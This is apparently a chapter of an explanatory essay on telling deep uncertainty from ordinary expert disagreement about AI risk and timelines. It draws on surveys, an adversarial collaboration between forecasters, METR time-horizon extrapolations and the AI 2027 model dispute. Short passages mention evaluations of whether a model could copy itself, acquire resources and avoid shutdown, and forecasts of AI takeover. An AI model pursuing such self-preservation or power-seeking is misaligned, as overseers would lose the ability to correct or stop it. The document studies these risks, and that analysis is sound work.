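Analysts can also mistake answers to different questions for a disagreement. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This doesn't conflict with a median estimate of 10%, since someone can think the chance of disaster is 10% and still worry more about harm that is already happening.

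Careless answers widen the spread as well. Analysts can check for them by asking each person similar questions and looking for contradictions. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its method explains that the 2023 respondents each answered two differently worded questions about outcomes as bad as extinction. Analysts can also repeat a question exactly. Surveys of people seldom do this, but Kauk did it with language models, asking each one the extinction question five times. Only 54% of the variance in single answers came from lasting differences between the models and their settings, and the rest came from the same model answering differently on another try. The proportion may differ for people, but some of the spread in any one-shot survey is likely to be noise of this kind.

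How people come to be in a sample can also affect how much disagreement a survey finds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard University answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey before the event began. Their median fell in the 40% to 60% band, and their mean was 50.5%. The researchers' median was 5%, but the comparison can't show how much of the gap is a real difference of opinion. The audience had chosen to attend, their question had an extra word about progress being unimpeded, their answers came in bands, and more than two years of AI progress separated the surveys.

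The AI Impacts survey has a milder form of the problem, because about nine in ten of the people invited in 2024 didn't reply. If people with extreme views were more likely to reply, the survey exaggerates how much experts disagree. In 2023 Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This is somewhat reassuring, but nobody can compare the opinions of people who replied with those of people who didn't.

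Finally, some people gain from giving a particular answer. Wladawsky-Berger notes that the leaders of AI companies predict human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, earlier than the median LEAP expert does. Executives who need investors have a reason to name early dates, but they also see unreleased systems, so their forecasts may be better informed. An outsider can't easily separate the two explanations. An analyst can instead calculate the spread of forecasts with and without the interested parties. If it is wide either way, their interests did not create the disagreement.

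### When agreement is worth little

A narrow spread can also be misleading. People who hear a respected colleague's estimate tend to move towards it, and a published median can have the same effect on a whole field. This herding can make a group look settled when its members have only copied one another. The ministry avoided some of it by collecting answers in private. In a Delphi study, participants see one another's answers between rounds, so analysts should keep the first-round answers.

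A panel may also consist of people who already thought alike. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25. They found seven participants by searching the literature for phrases such as "intelligence explosion", and ten through professional connections and participants' recommendations. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, but people who write about a danger are more likely than others to think it serious. Field and colleagues did ask participants to suggest people who might disagree with them, which is an easy precaution for anyone assembling a panel.

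Similar problems can affect much larger panels. Saeri and colleagues could calculate a participation rate for two of the recruitment channels in their Delphi study, where 163 of the 826 people invited took part. Participants needed two years in a relevant job or at least three substantial research contributions. People who qualify have chosen to work on or near AI risk, so a sceptic who left the subject because it seemed overblown may never be invited. The bias can also run the other way. According to Portfolio, the 2024 AI Impacts survey probably contains too few people from the leading companies, because these companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts took its addresses.

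Kauk's main result is an extreme case of agreement between sources that are not independent. In November 2026 he asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts extinction question. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers were between 3.5% and 15.8%. The human answers from 2023 varied five times as much. Such close agreement among 241 human experts would be strong evidence that the first sign was absent.

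But the models learned from much of the same text, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that their position is unlikely to be an independent judgement and may convey a consensus that does not exist among people. A standard formula shows how quickly shared sources reduce the value of a large panel:

Effective number of sources = *n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*]

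Here *n* is the number of sources and *r* is the correlation between the errors of any two of them. The 241 models count as 241 independent sources if *r* is 0, but as only about two if *r* is 0.5. Kauk did not measure *r*, and nobody can measure it for a question with no known answer, but a value near 0 is hard to believe. The same calculation applies to twelve advisers who all studied under one professor.

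The models' estimates also show that agreement on a number is different from confidence in it. Each model gave a range around its estimate. The newer models' estimates were closer together than the older models', but the upper ends of their ranges were higher, which indicates more doubt. Everyone on a human panel could likewise answer 10% because it seems a respectable figure for something nobody understands. The panel would show no disagreement, but its members would still meet the "do not know" half of the definition.

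### Unequal information

If the twelve advisers are independent, careful and have no stake in the result, and their first answers are still far apart, the ministry knows only that they disagree today. Deep uncertainty requires that they *cannot* agree in the time available.

The engineers might have seen the results of a trial in which AI systems processed a month of insurance claims without supervision, while the economists might have read a survey showing how slowly employers reorganise their offices. Either group could have a good reason for its estimate and still change it within an hour of seeing the other's evidence. Their first answers would look the same as those of advisers who had seen all the evidence and still disagreed about how AI affects work. To tell these cases apart, the ministry has to let the advisers exchange evidence and then ask them again.

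## Testing whether the disagreement lasts

If the ministry's advisers start 70 points apart but agree after an afternoon of exchanging evidence, the ministry can plan around their shared estimate. Even a gap of 15 points is a sign of deep uncertainty if it remains after months of argument and the ministry would decide differently depending on which estimate it used.

### Why some disagreements should not last

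In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved a theorem about disagreement between rational Bayesians who share a prior, meaning the probabilities they held before seeing any evidence. As *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* summarises it, they must give the same probability once their current probabilities and their rationality are common knowledge. Common knowledge is a strong condition. Each person has to know the other's probability, know that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. But they don't have to share their evidence, because each can treat the other's conclusion as evidence.

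Suppose two advisers both start with a 50% forecast that automation is coming by 2035. Both think that trials of office software succeed two times in three if it is and one time in three if it isn't. The first adviser privately sees two successes and moves to 80%. The second privately sees one failure and moves to 33%. When they tell each other their new forecasts, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 67%. The table changes one part of this example at a time.

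| What differs | First adviser ends at | Second adviser ends at |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 67% |
| They never exchange figures or results | 80% | 33% |
| The second adviser started at 10% | 67% | 18% |
| The second adviser thinks trials reveal nothing about what employers will do | 67% | 50% |

In the last two rows, the advisers have shown each other every result and still disagree. So when sensible people keep disagreeing, either they haven't really exchanged what they know, or they have different priors or different models of what the evidence means. More talking can fix only the first problem. The other two match the definition of deep uncertainty, since the advisers don't share a probability or a model.

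Real advisers don't meet Aumann's conditions. *The Unilateralist's Curse* notes doubts about whether people ever share a prior, and adds that whatever makes it hard to share data can also make it hard to share honest estimates. So the theorem is more useful for explaining why a disagreement has lasted than for predicting that one will end.

### Discussion between opponents

The most direct test is to have the two sides argue and see whether they still disagree. The ministry collects private estimates from its advisers, lets them exchange evidence, asks each side to write out the other's case until the other side accepts it, and then collects private estimates again. The disagreement has lasted if both sides complete the writing exercise and their estimates still fall on different sides of a threshold. If one side can't state the other's reasons, the exchange has failed, and the ministry can't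 tell from the test whether the uncertainty is deep.

Before the discussion, the median answer was 9% among the ministry's economists and 47.5% among its engineers. Suppose that, two weeks after reading each other's evidence, the economists answer 5, 8, 10, 12, 15, 18, 20 and 25%, and the engineers 25, 30, 50 and 65%. The gap between the medians has shrunk from 38.5 points to 26.5. The one adviser who favoured the full service no longer does, but seven would wait and five would run the pilot, so the advisers still disagree enough to affect the decision.

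In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a much longer test of this kind, on whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Specialists and superforecasters had failed to persuade each other in its 2022 tournament, and some readers, including the blogger Scott Alexander, suspected that many participants had never properly absorbed the arguments. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 follow-up, an adversarial collaboration in which opponents worked together to find out why they disagreed. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a version of the paper in 2025.

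The researchers recruited 22 people. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasoning well. The other eleven, the "concerned" participants, were AI safety researchers and generalists with knowledge of AI, whom the researchers expected to answer above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, suggested the first candidates. The study defined an existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that for a million years kept either the population below a million or world output below $1 trillion a year.

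Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a call with an opponent in which both had to summarise the other's view. The sceptics also read background material on AI risk, and most of them attended question sessions with outside specialists.

| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
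|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth, and the ratio of odds fell from about 333 to about 208. The most worried sceptic still gave a lower figure than the least worried member of the concerned group. The debate caused little of this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4, which came just before the project.

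In a closing survey, participants listed the best arguments for both positions, and Rosenberg and colleagues judged that each camp described the other's case much as the other camp did. This is fairly good evidence that the two sides understood each other, although the researchers made the comparison themselves and some participants complained that their opponents had misunderstood them. The study therefore mostly rules out the second row in the table of advisers above and leaves different priors and different models.

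### What would have closed the gap

The participants also looked for cruxes, here meaning questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates for 2100. They and the researchers produced about 250 ideas. The participants made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of these and spent about an hour each on four questions.

Rosenberg and colleagues explain an ideal crux with two invented forecasters. Alice puts the chance of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both would put it at about 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and below 1% if it didn't. They disagree only about whether the growth will happen, so by 2030 they will almost agree about extinction.

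None of the real questions came close to this. The question that would bring the camps closest together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the pair of opponents in the middle of the ranking, the answer would on average narrow the gap from 22.7 points to 21.48, or by about 5%. A yes would move the median sceptic from 0.1% to 1%, which is a tenfold increase but less than one point of a gap of more than 20.

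Two favourite topics of public debate made no difference to the median person in either group: whether American growth averages 4% a year, and whether the government requires AI models to pass tests before release. There was also little overlap between the questions that mattered most to each group. The concerned group cared about progress in making AI systems safe, while the sceptics cared about lethal technology and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. For each group, the most informative question was whether people it already trusted would change their minds.

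The 5% figure may understate how much evidence could narrow the disagreement. Nobody asked the participants how they would respond if several surprising things happened together, and better cruxes may exist. The institute suggests that people who disagree this much are unlikely to have a single question that would reconcile them, because if they had one, they would already disagree less. But Alice and Bob do have such a question, so this can't be true in general.

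### What remained

Both camps thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. They disagreed about what would follow, and how fast. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. When the researchers asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as the loss of half the population, the median probability was 40% among the concerned and 30% among the sceptics. This near-agreement is hard to interpret because the period and the list of outcomes changed at the same time. Still, it suggests that much of the dispute is about timing, and that a planner who cares about 2100 can face deep uncertainty even when long-run forecasts are fairly close.

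Rosenberg and colleagues trace the rest of the disagreement to broader views of the world. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. In an interview that 80,000 Hours summarised in *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, Karger added that the sides differ over how well humanity can coordinate and how resilient it is. These are differences in priors and models, and two more months of calls would probably not remove them.

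One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary largely shared the concerned group's views but found the focus on extinction misleading, because they thought human extinction about five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general. This is a fair complaint. One of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates had only moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that people survive, which looks like convergence in the results but isn't. Still, changing the definition doesn't remove the disagreement. Asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median sceptic answered 1% and the median concerned participant 32%. Another reader argued that one of the criteria in the METR question was much harder to meet than the others and would take a team of human engineers. If so, a "no" in 2030 would be weaker evidence of safety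 than it sounds.

The bigger limitation is that the researchers chose the 22 participants for their strong disagreement, so the study can't show how many ordinary AI researchers would change their views after 80 hours of argument.

### Asking the same people again

A repeated survey is cheaper than an adversarial collaboration and can run for years, but it has to follow the same people. When a survey draws a new sample each time, as AI Impacts does, a change in the median may reflect a change in who replied. If each person's answers are linked across rounds, the ministry can see whether the economists and engineers continue to disagree as new evidence comes in. The disagreement has lasted if most of the original gap between the groups remains and few people have crossed a threshold.

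Linked answers also show whether individual advisers changed their minds, which can't be seen from the overall spread. Suppose four advisers answer 10, 10, 80 and 80% this year, and next year the same four, in the same order, answer 80, 80, 10 and 10%. The spread is identical, but every adviser has switched positions. They don't have a lasting disagreement, but they do meet the other half of the definition, because they don't know what they think.

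The groups should be defined by something other than the first answers, such as profession. People who give unusually high answers once tend to give lower ones the next time, because some of them happened to answer higher than they usually would. If the ministry compares the quarter of respondents with the highest answers to the quarter with the lowest and then asks both again, the gap will seem to narrow even if no opinion has changed.

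One crux in the adversarial collaboration was a repeated survey of this kind. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38%. Participants estimated how likely it was that the same superforecasters' median would be 5% or more in 2030. The concerned group's median answer was 30%, and the sceptics' was 5%. This question was the most informative one for the sceptics, whose median estimate of the chance of catastrophe would be 1% if their peers' median rose that far and 0.02% if it didn't.

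### Before and after an event

The third test uses an event that bears on the question. Before it happens, each person writes down what they would conclude from each possible result. Afterwards they answer the main question again. The disagreement has persisted if everyone accepts what happened and their answers are still about as far apart. It has also persisted if both sides claim the same result as support, though writing down their conclusions beforehand makes this harder.

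Events may have ended a wide disagreement about AI in mathematics. In 2025, a quarter of the LEAP experts gave a probability of 30% or less, and a quarter gave 81% or more, that AI would solve, or on one account substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal system had solved one of these problems by proving that the standard equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. OpenAI published a written proof and a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step.

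That claim has not been fully verified. Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed that the 166-page proof was technically correct but found it very hard to read. In October, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) showed that the estimate at one step is stronger in the written proof than in the Lean version, so a computer check of the Lean code doesn't guarantee that the written proof is correct. Anders Hansen of Cambridge, who led that work, still thinks the code contains a genuine solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs.

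A stronger case followed in November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its main library certified the statement and the proof. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several programs checked the proof. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge chose the approach, and Anthropic's model Claude then made advances that went beyond what he knew of some of the mathematics.

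If substantial assistance counts, the expert who said 30% and the one who said 81% now have little left to disagree about. If the question requires formal recognition, they may have to wait. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, requires publication, a two-year delay and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). No journal had published a full human-readable account by December 2026, so the delay can't end before late 2028, which still leaves more than a decade before 2040. An event with a 30% chance often happens, so this doesn't show that the 81% group had the better model.

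The same news would have done little to settle the argument about catastrophe. One crux in the adversarial collaboration was whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 20% if it did and about 24% if it didn't, while the sceptics' was 0.12% if it did and 0.10% if it didn't. An event can settle one disagreement about AI and barely change another, even among people who all accept that it happened.

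### Misreading the result

People who have spent weeks talking to each other may bring their estimates closer together out of politeness. An adviser who says 45% in the meeting may go back to 15% at home. The ministry can ask for estimates again in private a month later, and ask each person whose estimate changed which fact or argument changed it. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, only one cited a better understanding of the evidence on extinction itself, in this case how often other species died out after humans appeared.

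The opposite error is to mistake stubbornness for depth. Before any discussion, each adviser should name a result that would change their estimate. Someone who can't think of one is a poor witness to how uncertain the question is. But failing to move isn't proof of stubbornness, particularly for people who start very low. A coherent forecaster's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. So:

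Chance of later reaching *q* or more ≤ present estimate ÷ *q*

A sceptic at 0.1% can expect at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%, however open-minded they are.

Scholars in other fields also report mixed results from working with their opponents. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% gave a more complicated answer, often that they now understood when each theory held. People can therefore come to understand better why they disagree even when their estimates don't change.

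It also matters who is being stubborn. The ministry can replace an adviser who ignores evidence, but not the treasury. If the treasury won't change its view, the ministry still has to act without an agreed probability, although it shouldn't tell the public that the evidence can't settle the matter.

Finally, the test may be too short. Eight weeks of discussion couldn't include the results of cruxes due in 2030, and the same amount of discussion among the LEAP experts in 2025 might well have left them disagreeing as much as before. The right length is the time until the decision. If the ministry has to choose in March, it can record that its advisers still disagreed then, with their reasons, and repeat the test when it next reviews the pilot.

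## Comparing formal models of the same question

Advisers who still disagree after weeks of discussion may have different ideas of how AI changes office work. A formal model puts such an idea into equations, so other people can see its assumptions and calculate what follows from them. If several credible models use the same data but give answers that would lead the ministry to different decisions, that is the second sign of deep uncertainty.

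### Doubt within a model and doubt between models

Suppose one adviser thinks the amount of office work AI does unsupervised doubles at regular intervals. If everyone accepts that equation but is unsure whether the interval is twelve months or eighteen, they face parameter uncertainty. Now suppose a second adviser thinks each doubling will come faster than the last because AI helps to build better AI, and a third thinks growth will level off once firms have handed over the easy work. Doubt about which adviser is right is structural uncertainty, because it concerns the equation itself. A few more years of data will usually narrow down the interval, but they may not show which adviser is right, because the three curves can look alike for a long time.

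To compare models, an analyst collects several that rest on different assumptions, gives them the same data and starting date, and varies the uncertain values within each one. The total spread of answers then has two parts:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y|M)] + Var(E[Y|M])

Here *Y* is the answer, *M* is the model, E is an average and Var is the variance (the standard deviation squared). The first term is the average variance within the models, and the second is the variance between the models' average answers.

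Suppose the ministry has two models of when AI will do most office work. The fast model's average estimate is 6 years from now, with a standard deviation of 2 years, and the slow model's is 18 years, with a standard deviation of 4. The ministry's deadline, the end of 2035, is about nine years away. If each model's estimates follow a bell curve, the chance that AI will do most office work by then is 93% in the fast model and 1% in the slow one.

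| Weight on the fast model | Variance within models | Variance between models | Share between models | Chance by the deadline | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.8 | 13.0 | 47% | 10% | Wait |
| 50% | 10.0 | 36.0 | 78% | 47% | Pilot |
| 90% | 5.2 | 13.0 | 71% | 84% | Full service |

The formula needs a weight for each model, and the weights may be exactly what the advisers disagree about. Here the weights determine which of the three options looks best. They also change the share of variance between models, although the models stay the same, so no single share can measure how deep the uncertainty is. It is more useful to try a range of weights and check what the ministry would do if it believed each model alone. It would build the full service if it believed the fast model and wait if it believed the slow one, so the conflict between the models affects the decision.

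### Extrapolating METR's time horizon

A well-known series of measurements shows how this works with real data. METR, the organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate. The length of a task is the time a skilled person needs for it. METR has each AI model attempt each task several times, and then fits a curve:

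Chance of success = 1 ÷ [1 + (*t* / *h*)^β]

Here *t* is the length of the task, β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which that chance is 50%.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a 50% horizon of 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. A working month of 167 hours is about 31 times as long, or roughly five doublings. How long those doublings take depends on which data the analyst fits the trend to. The table gives the number of days for the horizon to grow from 320 minutes to one working month, and to 125 working years for one person. In the "steady" columns the doubling time stays the same, and in the "accelerating" columns each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

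| Data since | Doubling time | One month, steady | One month, accelerating | 125 years, steady | 125 years, accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 89 days | 440 | 360 | 1,380 | 710 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 650 | 530 | 2,030 | 1,050 |
| 2019 | 196 days | 980 | 800 | 3,050 | 1,580 |

For the month-long task, the doubling time matters much more than whether growth is steady or accelerating. If all six combinations are equally likely, the choice between steady and accelerating growth accounts for about 9% of the variance for that task and 47% for the 125-year task, and the share rises towards 83% for still longer tasks. Analysts who disagree about this choice can therefore ignore their disagreement when planning for next year, but not when planning for the next decade.

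The starting figure is also uncertain, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes. At a doubling time of 131 days, this puts the month-long task about 500 to 770 days away. But an error in the starting figure shifts every later date by the same number of doublings, while an error in the shape of the trend matters more the further ahead the forecast goes.

Choosing a starting year also involves more than setting a parameter. An analyst who uses only data since 2024 is assuming that the trend changed around then and that the new pace will last. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* reports the faster pace but predicts that it will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizeable fraction of computing budgets. The fitted line can't confirm that causal claim. If the analyst uses data since 2023, the doubling time could still be anywhere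 from 107 to 161 days, which puts the month-long task 530 to 800 days away. The three starting years in the table give a wider range, from 440 to 980 days.

This example also shows why the models need the same data. In its January update, METR added, removed or revised many tasks. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and its estimate of Opus 4.5's horizon rose from 289 minutes to 320. Two analysts using the same equations, one with the old results and one with the new, would predict dates almost 200 days apart for when AI reaches the month-long task.

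### How the measurement depends on its own model

The 320 minutes is the output of a statistical model. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) reported that a mistake in METR's fitting method had raised the 50% horizons of recent AI models. Correcting it lowered them by up to 20%. METR then tried other reasonable modelling choices, mostly on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time, about 12 hours.

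| Change | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Fit a different reasonable curve | Down by up to 35% for recent models |
| Use only tasks that METR has never published | Down 40% for Opus 4.6, to about 7 hours |
| Count no task as longer than 8 hours | Down 10–15% for recent models |
| Correct for errors in the task lengths | Perhaps down 30% for the leading models, but anything from 0 to 60% is possible |
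| Draw a different sample of tasks | Often up or down by a factor of two |

The choice of curve matters because AI models occasionally fail at very easy tasks. METR's curve gives such failures almost no probability, so a few of them make the fitted slope shallower, which raises the 50% horizon. When METR counted all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change improved its record.

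METR also tested about ten curves by hiding a family of related tasks, fitting each curve to the rest and checking how well it predicted the hidden results. A version with one slope for every AI model did best, but several others came close. The data therefore don't show which curve is right, but they limit the disagreement, with most of the alternatives staying within METR's wide confidence intervals.

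Uncertain task lengths are a less obvious weakness. METR estimates that 80% of individual people's times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. It had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The tasks listed as longest probably include many whose lengths the researchers overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the best AI models.

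These errors matter less for a distant forecast than the shape of the curve does. Cutting the horizon by 40% adds about three-quarters of a doubling, or roughly three months at a doubling time of 131 days. In the earlier table, changing the curve's shape moved the forecast for the 125-year task by more than two and a half years at the same doubling time. But several of METR's corrections lower recent horizons more than older ones, so they would also slow the trend.

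### The dispute over AI 2027

In April 2025 a group of forecasters called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a story in which AI becomes superhuman within about two years. The timelines model published with it estimated when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply.

The simpler of the model's two methods started with the 80% time horizon, then about 15 minutes, and a doubling time of about 4.5 months. It extended the trend until the horizon was long enough for a superhuman coder. One forecaster, Eli Lifland, set that length at 10 years, and another, Nikola Jurkovic, set it at 1.5 months. The method then moved the date earlier to account for AI speeding up AI research. The forecasters gave about 45% weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the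 last. Their second method started from the date when AI would match top human scores on a set of research engineering tasks, then added the estimated time for the further steps needed to do real work.

In June 2025 the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, argued that the structure of the model had little support. One objection was mathematical. If the first doubling takes *T* months and each later one takes a fraction *d* of the time before it, the total time for endlessly many doublings is finite when *d* is below 1:

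*T* + *Td* + *Td*² + … = *T* ÷ (1 − *d*) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

The horizon on this curve becomes infinite in less than four years. The starting horizon isn't in the formula, so beginning at a billionth of a second instead of 15 minutes would give the same date.

The AI Futures Project replied in December with *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. It argued that nobody should change the starting horizon without also changing the first doubling time, because how easy a doubling is depends on how capable the AI already is. An AI with a much shorter horizon would be further back on the same curve, where doublings take longer. This is a reasonable answer to the thought experiment, but it isn't evidence that each doubling takes 10% less time. The forecasters admitted that they had spent little time comparing curves before publication and had picked a simple one. Lifland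 later checked that curve against his intuitions about coding projects, and it seemed to him to speed up too much at short horizons compared with long ones.

titotal's most useful exercise was to draw several curves that could each claim to fit METR's data, provided one accepted a plausible reason for ignoring some of the points. Here are five of the six, with the dates at which they reach the two forecasters' thresholds.

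| Curve | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time than the last | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| Steady doubling at the pace of 2024–2025 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gradual acceleration that never becomes infinite | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Steady doubling at the pace since 2019 | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

Some of these curves fit only part of the record, but titotal found the same problem when fitting two accelerating curves to all of it. Each curve had three adjustable values, and the two looked nearly identical on a graph of the past. One predicted an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other predicted a horizon of a few months.

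The forecasters agreed that many lines fit the data, and said they relied more on conceptual arguments for acceleration. One argument is that an AI system better than people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If such a system arrives on some definite date, the horizon must have passed every finite length by then, which steady doubling can't achieve. Another is that long tasks depend heavily on planning and noticing mistakes, and these skills carry over from one long task to the next, so progress on long tasks should come faster.

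titotal doubted both arguments. An infinite horizon seemed an unreasonable thing to expect, and AI systems have fewer worked examples to learn from for a year-long job than for a short one. The first argument also leaves the timing open. Even someone who accepts it could expect steady doubling until shortly before the horizon becomes infinite, as the forecasters themselves conceded. They thought an earlier bend more likely, and the existing measurements can't show whether they are right.

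Results from later in 2025 didn't settle the matter. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis covering results through December, compared steady doubling, two forms of acceleration and a curve that levels off. All four fitted about equally well, but the curve that levels off almost never reached a one-month horizon. Thomas Kwa, who worked on METR's original study, objected that the reanalysis left out the oldest AI models, which might have ruled out some of the curves. The analyst added them, and all four still fitted about equally well.

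### Revisions to the model

Fixing the errors that titotal and another critic had found, along with making some smaller improvements, moved the simpler method's median date with Lifland's values from August 2027 to November 2029. One programming error accounted for nine months of that shift. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

The group then rebuilt the model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model had, largely because it assumed AI would speed up research less before that point. Three months later, Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported slightly earlier dates again, using a method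 that also drew on AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up their work.

Forecasters ought to respond to evidence, so revisions alone don't show that a question is deeply uncertain. A stronger sign is that the new model's forecast still depends so much on one value. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that the factor *d* could by itself move the automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. Although *d* is listed as one of the model's 33 parameters, it determines the model's structure, because growth is steady if *d* is 1, speeds up if it is lower and slows down if it is higher. An analyst who counted *d* as an ordinary parameter would find all 21 years of this spread within one model and might conclude that there was no structural uncertainty. Checking whether any single value changes the shape of the curve before splitting the variance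 would help avoid this mistake.

### Conflicts that data have already settled

Some conflicts between models disappear once an analyst checks each model against past events, for example by running it backwards. When titotal did this with the original *AI 2027* model, it implied that AI tools in 2022 had made research slower than having no tools at all, which contradicted the forecasters' own estimates. The cause was a programming error that shifted the model's forecast by nine months. Anyone who had compared the uncorrected model with a slower one would have mistaken the effect of this error for part of a disagreement about AI.

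One of titotal's five curves has also turned out to be wrong. On the 20% curve, superhuman coders arrive by mid-2026, but in August 2026 the AI Futures Project was still forecasting the automation of coding. Keeping that curve in the comparison would exaggerate the spread. The curve that levels off at 10 hours is harder to rule out. titotal's curves are for 80% success, and METR's estimate of Opus 4.6's horizon at that success rate was only a little over an hour. Its 12-hour horizon is for 50% success, so it doesn't refute the curve.

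A model that reproduces the past may still be wrong about the future. After the nine-month error was fixed, the accelerating version of the *AI 2027* model matched the early data much better, but the forecasters admitted that this was largely luck, because they hadn't tested it before publication. Checking models against past data is better for ruling out bad ones than for choosing among the rest.

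### Agreement between related models

If all the models give similar answers, the analyst has to find out whether they could have given different ones. Climate scientists have long had this problem, because research groups share equations and make similar simplifications. Smith and Stern (2011), in *Uncertainty in science and its role in climate policy*, argue that the diversity of climate models does not reflect the real uncertainty about the future. If twenty models leave out the same process, their agreement is not evidence of what that process will do.

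AI forecasting has families of this kind. METR's simpler model has 8 parameters, and its median date for the near-complete automation of AI research is around 2032. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls it a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, so it gives the AI Futures Project little independent support. The forecasters behind *AI 2027* had taken many of their modelling choices from an earlier model by the researcher Tom Davidson. In their view, that model had a large error in some key values, and correcting it would move its median date for transformative AI from about 2040 to about 2030. An analyst who treated the three models as independent would give one set of ideas too much weight.

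Forecasts from different methods can also be less independent than they look. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. It treats this as stronger evidence than any one of them provides, but warns that influential models lack independent validation and that the field uses a narrow set of methods. Both points are fair, but survey respondents and prediction market traders can read the published models, so some of the movement may come from a common source.

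To check whether the models have common sources, the analyst can list where each one got its data, equations and main values. If several models share an assumption that an informed person disputes, the analyst can then change it in all of them. If their answers all shift together, as they would if every model used the same value of *d*, the models agreed earlier only because they shared that assumption.

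### Questions without a model

Some questions have no formal models to compare. The ministry wants to know about office work across a whole country, but METR's tasks come mainly from software and research. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) warns that a time horizon is not the length of time an AI system can work independently, although many readers take it that way. To use METR's data, the ministry would need an equation that converts a software time horizon into a share of unsupervised office hours. The equation would have to account for how employers reorganise, who is liable for mistakes and how often a person has to check the results. The advisers may disagree about which factors to include.

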